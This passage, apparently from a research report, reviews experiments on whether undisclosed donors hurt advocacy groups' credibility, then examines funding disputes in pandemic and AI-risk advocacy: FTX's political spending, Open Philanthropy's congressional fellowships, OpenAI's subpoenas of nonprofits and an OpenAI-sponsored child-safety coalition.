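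Ridout and his colleagues also varied the kind of donor. Campaigns often advertise their small donors as proof of integrity, but when both groups disclosed their donors, one funded by small donations gained nothing over one funded by large donors. Candidates may be different. Dowling and Miller (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship Between Candidate Funding Sources and Voter Evaluations*, found that people rated a candidate more highly when most of the money came from individuals rather than interest groups. Individuals can be rich, though, so this does not contradict the earlier result.

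In 2014 the Yale law professor Heather Gerken and two co-authors proposed that groups that would not name their donors should have to say so in their advertisements. Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, tested the idea on 2,020 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Participants read about a state senate race between an invented incumbent, Mike Erickson, and his challenger. They then watched a professionally made advertisement that attacked Erickson for voting to raise his own pay, among other things. The versions differed only in their endings. Some people saw no disclaimer. Others saw the usual statement that a group called USA Forward had paid, the same statement with the words "which does not disclose the identity of its donors", or a list of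 four top donors who had given between $1.1 million and $3 million each. In another version, the challenger's own campaign had paid.

The attack succeeded in every version. Erickson's rating dropped by more than one point on a five-point scale, and only 16 percent of the participants wanted to vote for him. The usual "paid for by" line made no measurable difference compared with no disclaimer. Gerken's line did no better, and the researchers suspected that it was too subtle for the average viewer. When the ad listed its millionaire donors, significantly more people said they would vote for Erickson than in the version that admitted to secrecy, and about as many as when his opponent was the sponsor. But the effect was small, since the result did not differ significantly from that of the version without a disclaimer.

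Admitting that it had secret donors did USA Forward no harm that the researchers could detect, while naming rich donors made its message somewhat less persuasive. Viewers liked the group least when they saw the donor list, although the gap between that rating and the one it received after admitting to secrecy was too small to be reliable. A group concerned only with the effect of its next advertisement would keep the names secret, which is an argument for laws like those of Arizona and San Francisco that require disclosure.

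Dowling and colleagues pointed out weaknesses in their experiment. The script accused Erickson of serving "special interests", so all participants were already thinking about money in politics when the disclaimer appeared, which may have blurred the differences between versions. The participants were not a representative sample. The researchers also asked how trustworthy and credible the sponsor seemed, the question that matters most for advocacy groups, but left the answers out of their manuscript to save space.

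In one count of state races in 2014, groups that did not disclose their donors had backed the winner or attacked the loser 63 percent of the time, compared with just under half for all independent groups. The groups were not assigned to races at random, so the difference may simply reflect that donors who want secrecy are better at choosing contests they can win.

### Candidates with anonymous supporters

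In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (2022), Abby Wood, a law professor at the University of Southern California, examined what happens to a politician who benefits from groups that do not disclose their donors. She set two experiments in a party primary for an open state senate seat. Because primary candidates belong to the same party, voters cannot use the party label to choose between them and have more reason to notice other things.

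The first experiment involved 504 people in a 2015 national survey. They read about two candidates, Julia Johnson and Pearl Conley, whom a local political scientist had rated from 1 to 100 for how liberal or conservative they were. Johnson's rating always matched the respondent's own position, while Conley's was 20 points away and usually more extreme. Some respondents, chosen at random, also saw grades from a group of nonpartisan transparency advocates. Johnson got a C because independent groups that let their donors remain anonymous had supported her campaign. Conley got an A because she and the groups supporting her disclosed more than the law required. The text never used the phrase "dark money".

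Among people who saw no grades, the two candidates were equally popular, at 55.3 points out of 100. Among those who saw the grades, Johnson scored about nine points lower, at 45.9, and Conley almost five points higher, at 59.9. Voting intentions shifted by nearly the same amounts. Johnson had broken no law, and the decision that lowered her rating was not hers, since the anonymous donors were supporting independent groups.

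Wood emphasises that respondents punished secrecy more than they rewarded openness. On trustworthiness, however, the reward was larger than the punishment. Johnson's rating fell by 3.9 points, while Conley's rose by 8.9. People seem to have liked Johnson much less without thinking her much less honest, and to have taken voluntary openness as a sign of honesty. If the same held for advocacy groups, publishing a donor list could gain them more trust than legal secrecy would lose them. But groups differ greatly from candidates, and this pattern comes from a single experiment.

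The grades also made the task easier than it is in real life. A letter grade from neutral experts shows readers how to judge a fact, which a campaign finance report does not do. Participants saw both grades together, so part of Johnson's loss may reflect the contrast with Conley's A. People who saw no grades barely reacted to the ideological distance between the candidates, so the grades may have been the only difference that stood out.

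Wood's second experiment, in 2019, dealt with some of these problems. In it, 1,490 people answered questions about their political views, then returned one to two weeks later and made six choices, each between two candidates. The candidates' features varied at random, including their occupation, grasp of the issues, fundraising total, and positions on whether state police should ask people about their immigration status and whether public schools should have to teach comprehensive sex education. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen while the other features also vary.

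Candidates who had discouraged support from groups with anonymous donors were 6 points more likely to be chosen than candidates who had accepted it. It made no difference whether the candidate had only received such support or had raised money for the group before entering the race. Every profile put the candidate in one of these three categories and none left the subject out, so the 6 points could be a reward for refusing the money, a punishment for taking it, or some of each.

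The experiment also allows a comparison between legal secrecy and breaking disclosure rules. Candidates who missed filing deadlines or left contributions out of their reports were 12 points less likely to be chosen, one of the largest effects in the study and similar to that of a weak grasp of the issues. Disclosing more than the law requires, such as by putting a map of donors on the campaign's website, added only about 2 points. On a five-point scale of trustworthiness, breaking the reporting rules lowered a candidate's rating by roughly a quarter of a point, and discouraging anonymous support raised it by about half as much. Most secret funding of advocacy is lawful, so the smaller effects are more relevant to it.

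Wood found little sign that reactions depended on party. Candidates who discouraged anonymous money gained 7 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans, even though the parties' leaders in Congress disagree sharply about disclosure. These candidates gained 8 points among the most liberal respondents and 11 among the most conservative. The effect held up fairly well when the candidate disagreed with the respondent about police or schools, ranging from 4 to 7 points. It was concentrated among people who follow political news closely, who are also the most likely to hear about an advocacy group's donors outside an experiment.

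Real elections provide some support. Wood and Christian Grose studied the FEC's audits of randomly selected campaigns after the 1976 election and found that incumbents whose audits revealed violations won a smaller share of the vote in the next election. Those politicians had broken the law, however, and official audit findings carry more weight than a newspaper report that a group has legally kept its donors private.

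### When people have other things to go on

Several researchers doubt that the effects of information about funding last in a real campaign. When Rhodes and colleagues (2019), whose work Wood summarises, put candidates from different parties against each other, party mattered more than anything participants learned about disclosure. Support from dark money groups still hurt a candidate, but less than in a primary. Wood puts the backlash against negative advertisements at 11 to 13 points, both for dark money groups in that study and for outside groups in a 2015 experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky. Some of that backlash is a reaction to the attack itself, regardless of who paid for it.

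David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, found an even weaker effect in ballot measure campaigns, where no candidate or party label appears on the ballot. *Disclosing Disclosure* (Carpenter, Primo and colleagues, 2014) summarises his earlier survey experiment, in which knowing the funders added almost nothing to what people learned from the other information a campaign normally provides. It also cites research finding that newspapers use disclosure data less than people commonly assume.

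Another conjoint experiment, with 390 participants from states that hold ballot initiatives, shows how this swamping works. Some participants compared two candidates for governor and saw only their finances. They avoided candidates with very large average donations, a dominant single donor or mostly out-of-state money. The rest also saw each candidate's party, ideology and experience, and for them nearly all of these effects vanished, leaving only a preference for in-state money. Even participants who saw only finances were not significantly put off by a largest donor whose identity was "not disclosed". In the ballot initiative part of the experiment, people again preferred campaigns with mostly in-state money, and little else about the finances mattered. A bond issue for sewage works, on which people probably hold weaker opinions, was a partial exception, as people were likelier to back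 a campaign with a large fundraising total or a small average donation.

Two differences in design may help reconcile these results with Wood's. Wood's candidates were competing in a primary, so party could not outweigh other information about them. Wood also stated plainly that the groups supporting a candidate had anonymous donors, while readers might take "identity not disclosed" in a table of figures for a gap in the paperwork, since small donors to federal candidates legitimately go unnamed.

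If a risk advocacy group campaigns on an issue that already divides the parties, most people will decide whether to believe the group before they learn anything about its funding. If the hazard is new, and people have few opinions about it and no party line to follow, information about funding could matter more, as it seemed to with the sewage bonds. This second claim is a guess, since the bond result was tentative and the experiment was not designed to test it.

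### The cost of being named

Experiments that measure only the audience's reaction leave out the donors, who may stop giving if their names become public. Carpenter and colleagues describe a national survey in which 82 percent of people favoured disclosing who gives to campaigns, but 56 percent opposed disclosing their own name, address and occupation, and 71 percent opposed disclosing their employer's name. Most said they would think twice before giving to a ballot issue campaign if their name and address would be published, and many feared retaliation. A later survey experiment by Raymond La Raja found that disclosure discouraged donors especially when their politics conflicted with those of the people they lived or worked with.

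People who say they would think twice about donating may still donate, so in 2012 Carpenter and his colleagues planned a test with real donations. They asked 1,063 candidates for Congress to post a notice on their donation pages for two weeks, telling donors that their details would appear in searchable online databases. They intended to compare these candidates' receipts with those of other campaigns. Only 21 candidates agreed, and the experiment never took place. Of the 21, all but one were challengers or were running for open seats, only one won, and their average share of the vote was 13 percent.

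The researchers concluded that candidates feared honesty would cost them money. That is plausible for the 57 who replied and refused, some of whom said they were worried about deterring donors, though others mentioned staff time or technical problems. It is less convincing for the 985 who never answered, because busy campaigns ignore much of their mail in September of an election year, including requests from academics.

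The evidence supports the weaker claim that many people want to know who funds politics but would prefer not to be named as donors themselves. A group that names its donors might gain some trust, as Conley did, but have less money to spend.

### Who finds out

The results of Pfau and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when concealment helps a group's credibility. Reading the press release raised a front group's credibility by 0.37 points, while reading the exposé as well left it 0.60 points below its starting level. If everyone who saw a real campaign reacted as these students did, the group's average credibility would still rise as long as fewer than 38 percent of them learned the truth (0.37 / (0.37 + 0.60) = 0.38). Very few advertisements attract that much scrutiny of their funding. The estimate is crude. It may overstate the benefit of secrecy, because an open group might have gained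 just as much from its press release. It may also overstate the harm of exposure, because the loss includes anger at the misleading names, which an honestly named group would not face.

The average also doesn't show the difference between the public, which rarely hears about undisclosed donors, and the partners, reporters and legislators who often do. A group could gain credibility with the public and lose it with everyone it has to work with. None of these experiments tested an advocacy group's members, staff or partners, or the journalists and legislators who deal with it. The participants most similar to these audiences were the doctors, who disagreed with one another.

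A more direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could attribute a real warning about a product to one advocacy group and vary what participants learn about its funding. In the first version, the group would name its donors. In the second, its funding would not come up. In the third, the group would say that it keeps its donors private and explain why, and in the fourth, a reporter would reveal that it keeps them private. Jillian Jordan's work on hypocrisy predicts that people would forgive the group that explained itself much more readily than the one a reporter exposed. The election experiments tested parts of this design, but they mostly measured candidates' popularity, and USA Forward's admission gave no reason for its secrecy.

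It is also unclear how long any loss of trust lasts, because the students last rated the front groups right after reading the news story. If people forget such a story as easily as Hovland and Weiss's subjects forgot their sources, a group whose donors were briefly in the news might regain casual readers' trust. An opponent could keep the story from fading, though, by repeating it at every hearing.

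## Funding of pandemic and AI risk advocacy, 2022–2024

None of those experiments tested how members of an advocacy movement react to bad news about its funding. Effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, received such news in November 2022, and researchers surveyed both its members and the public afterwards. Many effective altruists consider pandemics and advanced AI among the gravest dangers to humanity, and donors in or close to the movement provided much of the early money for work on both.

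Most of the criticism focused on two sources of this funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent heavily on the 2022 elections. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave mainly through Open Philanthropy, a grant maker now called Coefficient Giving.

### A known donor in Oregon

Bankman-Fried's main election committee, Protect Our Future, was a super PAC, so it had to name its donors. It began in January 2022 with the stated aim of electing "champions for pandemic prevention". By the end of June he had given $23 million of the $28 million it had raised, according to *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), a profile by FactCheck.org. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, had given another $1 million. When choosing candidates, the committee considered the endorsements of Guarding Against Pandemics, a policy group that Bankman-Fried partly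 financed and his brother ran.

Protect Our Future PAC (2023) reported to the FEC that it received $28.5 million over the election cycle. Nearly half of its spending for or against candidates went to one contest, the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*, which compiles the committee's filings, lists $10.5 million spent supporting Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer whose top priority was pandemic prevention, and $0.9 million opposing his rival Andrea Salinas.

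Oregonians knew that Bankman-Fried was paying, but many doubted his reasons. OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) reported that "pretty much everyone" was wondering why he cared so much about Flynn. He had an obvious commercial interest in Congress because he was trying to influence cryptocurrency regulation. A rival campaign's manager said that a "tax-dodging billionaire in the Bahamas" had no place in Oregon politics, according to Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency Billionaire's Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big* (2022). Flynn's campaign manager replied that Flynn had never met or talked to Bankman-Fried.

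Flynn lost on 17 May. He conceded after early returns showed Salinas ahead by 41 to 19 percent (Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022)). Salinas was a state legislator and Flynn a newcomer, which may explain much of the result. His donor seems a weaker explanation, because Protect Our Future also backed Lucy McBath in Georgia, Robert Garcia in California and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, and all three won their primaries.

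A smaller part of Flynn's support did have a hidden source. Justice Unites Us, a new super PAC that said it existed to support Asian Americans in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. It had made no other independent expenditure. Its April donor report, filed on 20 May, three days after the primary, listed a health care group, Protect Our Care, as the only donor (Justice Unites Us PAC, 2022). When a reporter called, Protect Our Care said it knew nothing about the gift. Justice Unites Us then changed the donor to Protect Our Future and called the mistake a "typo", according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022).

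Public First Action's gift to Latino Victory Fund in Colorado four years later followed much the same pattern. The late filing in Oregon concealed less, because voters already knew that Bankman-Fried was behind Flynn. But they could not see that an apparently separate Asian American group was also spending Bankman-Fried's money, which made Flynn's support look broader than it was. Protect Our Future's own reports were also partly late. According to ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac*, the group reported $14.1 million in receipts a month before the primary, but the $10.1 million it raised in April appeared only on 20 May.

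### Dark gifts and borrowed names

FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and it could not pay them all. Later that month its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, told the YouTuber Tiffany Fong that he had given about the same amount to each party. "All my Republican donations were dark," he said in the interview, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2022) reported for Fortune. He said he kept them undisclosed because reporters were "super liberal" and he "didn't want to have that fight", according to Blockworks' *Not Just Democrats*.

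Bankman-Fried gave an unusually frank reason for keeping donations secret. He wanted to avoid bad press, not threats or the loss of a job, which are the dangers that defenders of donor privacy usually cite. Press coverage described him as a big Democratic donor, which missed half of his giving if his account is true. Mendoza (2022) reported in *SBF says he secretly donated to Republicans as much as Democrats* that he also claimed to be the Republicans' "third biggest" donor that year. Outsiders cannot check either claim, and his word is weak evidence because a jury later convicted him of fraud.

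Some FTX money reached politics illegally through straw donors, people who lend their names to someone else's contributions. Federal law forbids this practice. Singh pleaded guilty in February 2023 to several crimes, including conspiracy to make unlawful political contributions. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, admitted the same offence that September. Singh's recorded gifts went mostly to Democrats and liberal causes, while Salame appeared in the records under his own name as one of the Republicans' larger donors. A judge later sentenced Salame to seven and a half years in prison, partly for running an unlicensed money business.

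Prosecutors dropped a campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him for it. They kept the donations in the case as evidence of fraud, and alleged that he had used customers' deposits to pay for more than $100 million in political contributions before the 2022 midterms. In November 2023 a jury in New York convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, none of which was a campaign finance offence. He received a 25-year prison sentence in March 2024.

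A careful reader who finds a pass-through in the filings can tell that the original donor is not named, but a straw donor misleads the reader about who gave the money. The filings also don't show where a correctly named donor got the money. Anyone who looked up Protect Our Future in 2022 would have found Bankman-Fried's name, but nothing to suggest that the money came from his customers.

### The fellows in Congress

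In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings for Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's work on AI with three main partners, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related issue. A fourth fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for AI developers. US law lets nonprofits pay these fellows' salaries.

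Open Philanthropy advertised the programme under its own name, although Lazzaro described the influence as covert. Its grant record (Open Philanthropy, 2022) gives the first year's cost as $2,869,940 and lists all 15 fellows with their hosts. Five worked in government, including one in Heinrich's office, and the other ten worked at think tanks and similar organisations. However, someone who met one of the fellows in a Senate office would have had little reason to look up who paid them.

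The critics' better argument was about the purpose of the money. They said fellows from this network would steer Congress towards the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules that would restrict companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to AI companies and had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. A director at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later said that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since they present the fellows as working both for people who fear AI and for people who sell it.

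By the time of the reports, the fellowship programme was run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had helped launch. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its director, Remco Zwetsloot, responded to the criticism by saying that he had run the project independently from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their host offices decided what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to obtain specific policy outcomes. One fellow had helped run the government's free COVID test programme, and others studied subjects far from AI catastrophe, such as technology infrastructure in Africa.

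A funder can still influence policy without giving instructions if it selects people who share its priorities. The first call for applicants, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, was posted on the movement's online forum and said that the programme would look for "sufficient alignment" with Open Philanthropy's longtermist priorities, meaning its concern for how present choices affect the distant future. The next year's call, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, asked only for interest or expertise in the long-term effects of these technologies, and told applicants that fellows in Congress would help to draft legislation. Horizon now says that it does not screen applicants for ideology, and the Washington Examiner noted that some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI. The funder did not conceal its preference, since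 the first call was public, but a senator's constituents were unlikely to see it.

Technology companies used a similar arrangement. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and others were paying for AI specialists in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*). This intermediary obscured the interest behind the money more effectively, because few people would associate a respected scientific society founded in 1848 with companies facing regulation. The companies also had a more direct financial stake in the laws under discussion.

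### Hidden names and dominant donors

Critics of both donors often described their complaints as being about secrecy, even when publishing a list of names could not have resolved them. The table separates these complaints from those that disclosure could have resolved.

| Complaint | Was the donor's name public? | What could answer the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Unites Us named its donor after the primary | Too late for voters | Faster reporting |
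| Bankman-Fried gave to Republican causes through dark money | No | Donor lists from the groups that took the money |
| FTX executives lent their names to gifts | The name was false | Enforcement of the existing ban |
| One man paid for most of Flynn's advertising | Yes | More donors, or limits on gifts |
| One funder paid for most of the fellowship | Mostly | More donors, or public money for expert staff |

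The entry "mostly" reflects a gap in the fellowship's records. In 2022 Horizon received $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service* in Grantable, a database of nonprofits' grants. The foundation runs donor-advised funds, which let wealthy people recommend grants that it then makes in its own name. The money may well have come from Open Philanthropy, whose launch grants Zwetsloot had acknowledged, but Grantable does not identify the donor. Horizon could resolve this by disclosing the name.

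A complete list of funders would still show that Horizon relied heavily on one couple. Grantable records about $12 million in grants to Horizon in 2023, and all but $140,000 came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Zwetsloot agreed that Horizon needed a wider range of funders. He also said that fellowships were not a long-term solution and that the government needed its own permanent experts, which would end the dependence on private donors. Limiting gifts is a less practical remedy in elections because of the ruling in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*.

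### What members and the public thought after FTX

Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous donor, so the collapse of FTX was more likely than other funding scandals to damage the movement's credibility. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement, surveyed the movement's members. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a 2023 post on the movement's forum, compiled the results and compared them with surveys of students and the public.

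Members' satisfaction with the movement fell by between half a point and one point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. This is a larger fall than it sounds, because people who would give the movement a three have mostly left it. Of the 951 members who gave a rating both before and after the crisis, 43 percent gave a lower score afterwards, 53 percent the same score and 4 percent a higher one. Counting half of the unchanged scores as lower gives about 69 percent (42.7 + 53.2 / 2 = 69.3), where 50 percent would mean no overall change.

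Their trust in leaders suffered more. Over 30 percent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership, though most still trusted its organisations. Some members who commented on the post objected that leaders had gone quiet on their lawyers' advice and had announced no major changes. Still, 47 percent agreed that the community had responded well so far, while 21 percent disagreed.

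*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reported that average satisfaction with the movement fell from 6.99 shortly after FTX's collapse to 6.77 around the end of 2023. The starting figure differs from the 7.5 in the forum post, so only the change is comparable. The movement had other controversies in 2023, and FTX may not be the reason satisfaction kept falling. Donors were less shaken than members. Fundraisers for the movement's organisations reported that most big donors carried on as before, a few became more cautious about funding the movement itself, and others gave more to fill the gap FTX had left.

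The general public hardly noticed the FTX scandal's connection to effective altruism. A 2023 YouGov poll suggested that about one in five Americans knew of the movement, but the share fell to 3 percent when researchers checked whether people recognised the term, and to about 1 percent on a stricter test (*Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*). About 99 percent of those who knew of effective altruism never mentioned FTX, and their attitudes to the movement remained positive. Among 233 university students who had come across effective altruism, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried when interviewers asked what the term meant or where they had first heard it. These questions would have missed students who knew about the scandal and thought less of the movement but did not mention FTX.

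The few people who knew about both effective altruism and FTX rated the movement about 1.5 standard deviations lower than others who had heard of the movement. The estimate is very uncertain because the group was so small, and some of its members may have first heard of the movement through coverage of the fraud. Still, it suggests that public opinion held steady because people didn't know about the scandal, not because they forgave it. The front group experiment by Pfau and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since students' trust fell after they read the exposé.

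These surveys are weak evidence about how secrecy affects trust. Members were reacting to an enormous fraud and to their leaders' closeness to the man who committed it, and nobody asked them separately about his dark money or the straw donors. But if a scandal of that size barely reached the public, an undisclosed donor to a little-known group is even less likely to. Rethink Priorities' ties to the movement also gave it an interest in the results, although the figures it published about the movement's leaders were unflattering.

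Nobody appears to have surveyed the officials and legislative staff whom pandemic and AI risk advocates most need to convince. The forum post repeated claims that FTX had unusually alarmed people who work in policy. It called this plausible but said that effective altruists in policy jobs probably overestimated how much outsiders cared. Congressional offices did not stop accepting Horizon's fellows after the Politico reports. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows placed with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, though an office may accept a free expert without much trusting the expert's funder.

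## Accusations of hidden sponsors in AI policy, 2025–2026

Critics of the congressional fellowships relied on public grant records. In 2025 OpenAI went further and used a lawsuit to demand its critics' donor records, while a White House adviser blamed public distrust of AI on "propaganda money". In 2026 safety groups made similar accusations against the industry. Most of these disputes concerned lobbying, public campaigns and online posts rather than candidates, so election filings could settle few of them.

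### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a rival company, sued OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit business and tried to buy it in 2025. In the lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits, according to Particle News. Six had no part in the case. The seventh, Encode, is a small AI policy group that had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It had also worked on SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety.

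OpenAI suspected that competitors were secretly paying these groups. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held "direct equity stakes in competitors", and complained that the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them" (The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*). OpenAI subpoenaed the groups for donor information and every communication that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for documents about any part Musk had played in founding the group, according to a San Francisco Standard report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. The suspicion was not absurd, since Musk had the money and an obvious motive.

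Some of OpenAI's demands are harder to explain as a search for funding from Musk. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one personally on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Calvin said a sheriff came to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his messages about SB 53 to California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding.

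OpenAI suspected that Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, was connected to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, another group that received a subpoena. One of OpenAI's clues was that the coalition's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. But the owners were an elderly couple who had named the company after the street's former name. They told the Standard, "Elon doesn't know anything about it."

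Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, denied receiving money from Musk, and no published document appears to contradict them. But outsiders cannot confirm the denials, just as they could not establish whether environmental groups had taken Russian money. In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported. The complaint concerned his efforts to block OpenAI's restructuring.

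The court had let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's attempt to buy the company, but in August 2025 the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing "the scope of the discovery" OpenAI was attempting, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, at least at first. But when he tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one said the dispute between OpenAI and Musk was the reason.

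An unproved accusation did concrete damage to a small group, through the lawsuit rather than any visible loss of trust. The tactic also hurt OpenAI, since some of its own employees publicly questioned it. The company could have asked the groups for their donor lists in an open letter, and could fairly have criticised them for refusing. A subpoena would have revealed the donors' names to the company the groups were criticising, which is close to the danger that led the Supreme Court to protect the NAACP's membership list in 1958.

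### Sacks and the "propaganda money"

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that would hurt smaller competitors, a strategy known as regulatory capture. The same week, Kwon publicly questioned the motives of OpenAI's critics. *Silicon Valley scares AI security advocates* discusses the two attacks together because both men suggested that some safety advocates were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. Safety groups called this intimidation and recalled that in 2024 some venture capital firms had spread a rumour that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would send startup founders to jail.

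Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied later that month that the company had supported SB 53, whose heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that many startups were Anthropic's customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. This answers the charge about startups fairly well, but a company can still gain from rules that it already meets and its large rivals do not.

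In November Sacks broadened the accusation and argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Fortune (2025) reported that the "propaganda money" he had in mind came largely from effective altruists. According to Briefly, which reproduced parts of the article, he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

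The accusations are largely right about who provides the money. A few wealthy people pay for much AI safety work, and two of them, Moskovitz and Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, which gives them a stake in its success. But most of this funding was not secret, because Moskovitz's grant maker publishes its grants. A financial stake also does not show that a warning is insincere. Effective altruists were paying for work on the dangers of AI before Anthropic was founded in 2021.

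Sacks's claim that the donors created the public's distrust is much weaker. In a December 2021 poll, about a year before ChatGPT's release, more than 70 percent of respondents distrusted AI to drive buses or fly aeroplanes. Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, lists the poll in its compilation *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*, but other organisations conducted the polling. Campaigns may have sharpened existing worries or directed them towards particular laws.

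Sacks, who founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, also had financial interests. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Trump, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as having extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency while steering policy to the industry's benefit. If selling AI is a reason to discount Anthropic's support for regulation, Sacks's investments are a similar reason to discount his opposition.

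There is little evidence that these remarks hurt the safety groups in 2025. Anthropic's donations to Public First Action later made the accusation easier to repeat, because critics could point to an AI company funding a group that campaigned for AI rules.

### A coalition whose sponsor was on file

In California, OpenAI itself was accused of hiding its political spending. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews films, games and apps for families, had sponsored a 2025 bill to protect children from AI chatbots. OpenAI's lobbyists opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Common Sense and OpenAI then each proposed a ballot measure on the subject. On 9 January 2026 they announced a joint measure to replace both, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act. It would require chatbot companies to work out which users are children, ban advertising aimed at them, and undergo independent safety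 audits.

"We wrote this initiative to protect kids, and we welcome OpenAI's full support," James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense, said in the announcement (Common Sense Media (2026)). He argued that competing measures would confuse voters. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was unusually direct about the company's interest, saying that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license to be able to operate".

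The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers had formed a committee to promote the measure, according to a Mysterium VPN blog post summarising the San Francisco Standard's reporting. OpenAI pledged $10 million. California requires limited liability companies that finance campaigns to name their owners. OpenAI's form, *Statement of Members* (2026), gave the committee's registered name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI", followed by a reference to child safety. O'Leary, who had pressed the nonprofits about their funders, signed the form on 22 January.

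In February and March, organisers wrote to child safety groups asking for their support. The groups could find different information about the sponsor depending on where they looked.

| Where | When | Was OpenAI's role clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint announcement with Common Sense | 9 January | Yes, as a supporter of the measure |
| State campaign filing | 22 January | Yes, as the committee's sponsor |
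| Emails to child safety groups | February | No, they said "sponsored by Common Sense" |
| Coalition's homepage and list of members | 17 March, its public launch | No |

Several people who had offered support said they felt blindsided when they learned who was paying. One nonprofit leader told the Standard, "It's a very grimy feeling," but did not go as far as calling the organisers liars (Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*). At least two groups withdrew, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The Standard had described the coalition's policy priorities as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", so the groups that left were probably objecting to the sponsor and how they learned of it rather than to the policies.

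The state filing did not help them because they had no reason to search for it. California's rules are written for voters, regulators and reporters. An email asking a charity for its endorsement is not an advertisement, and it carried no disclaimer. Some news coverage also obscured OpenAI's role. Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises a local television report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed without it.

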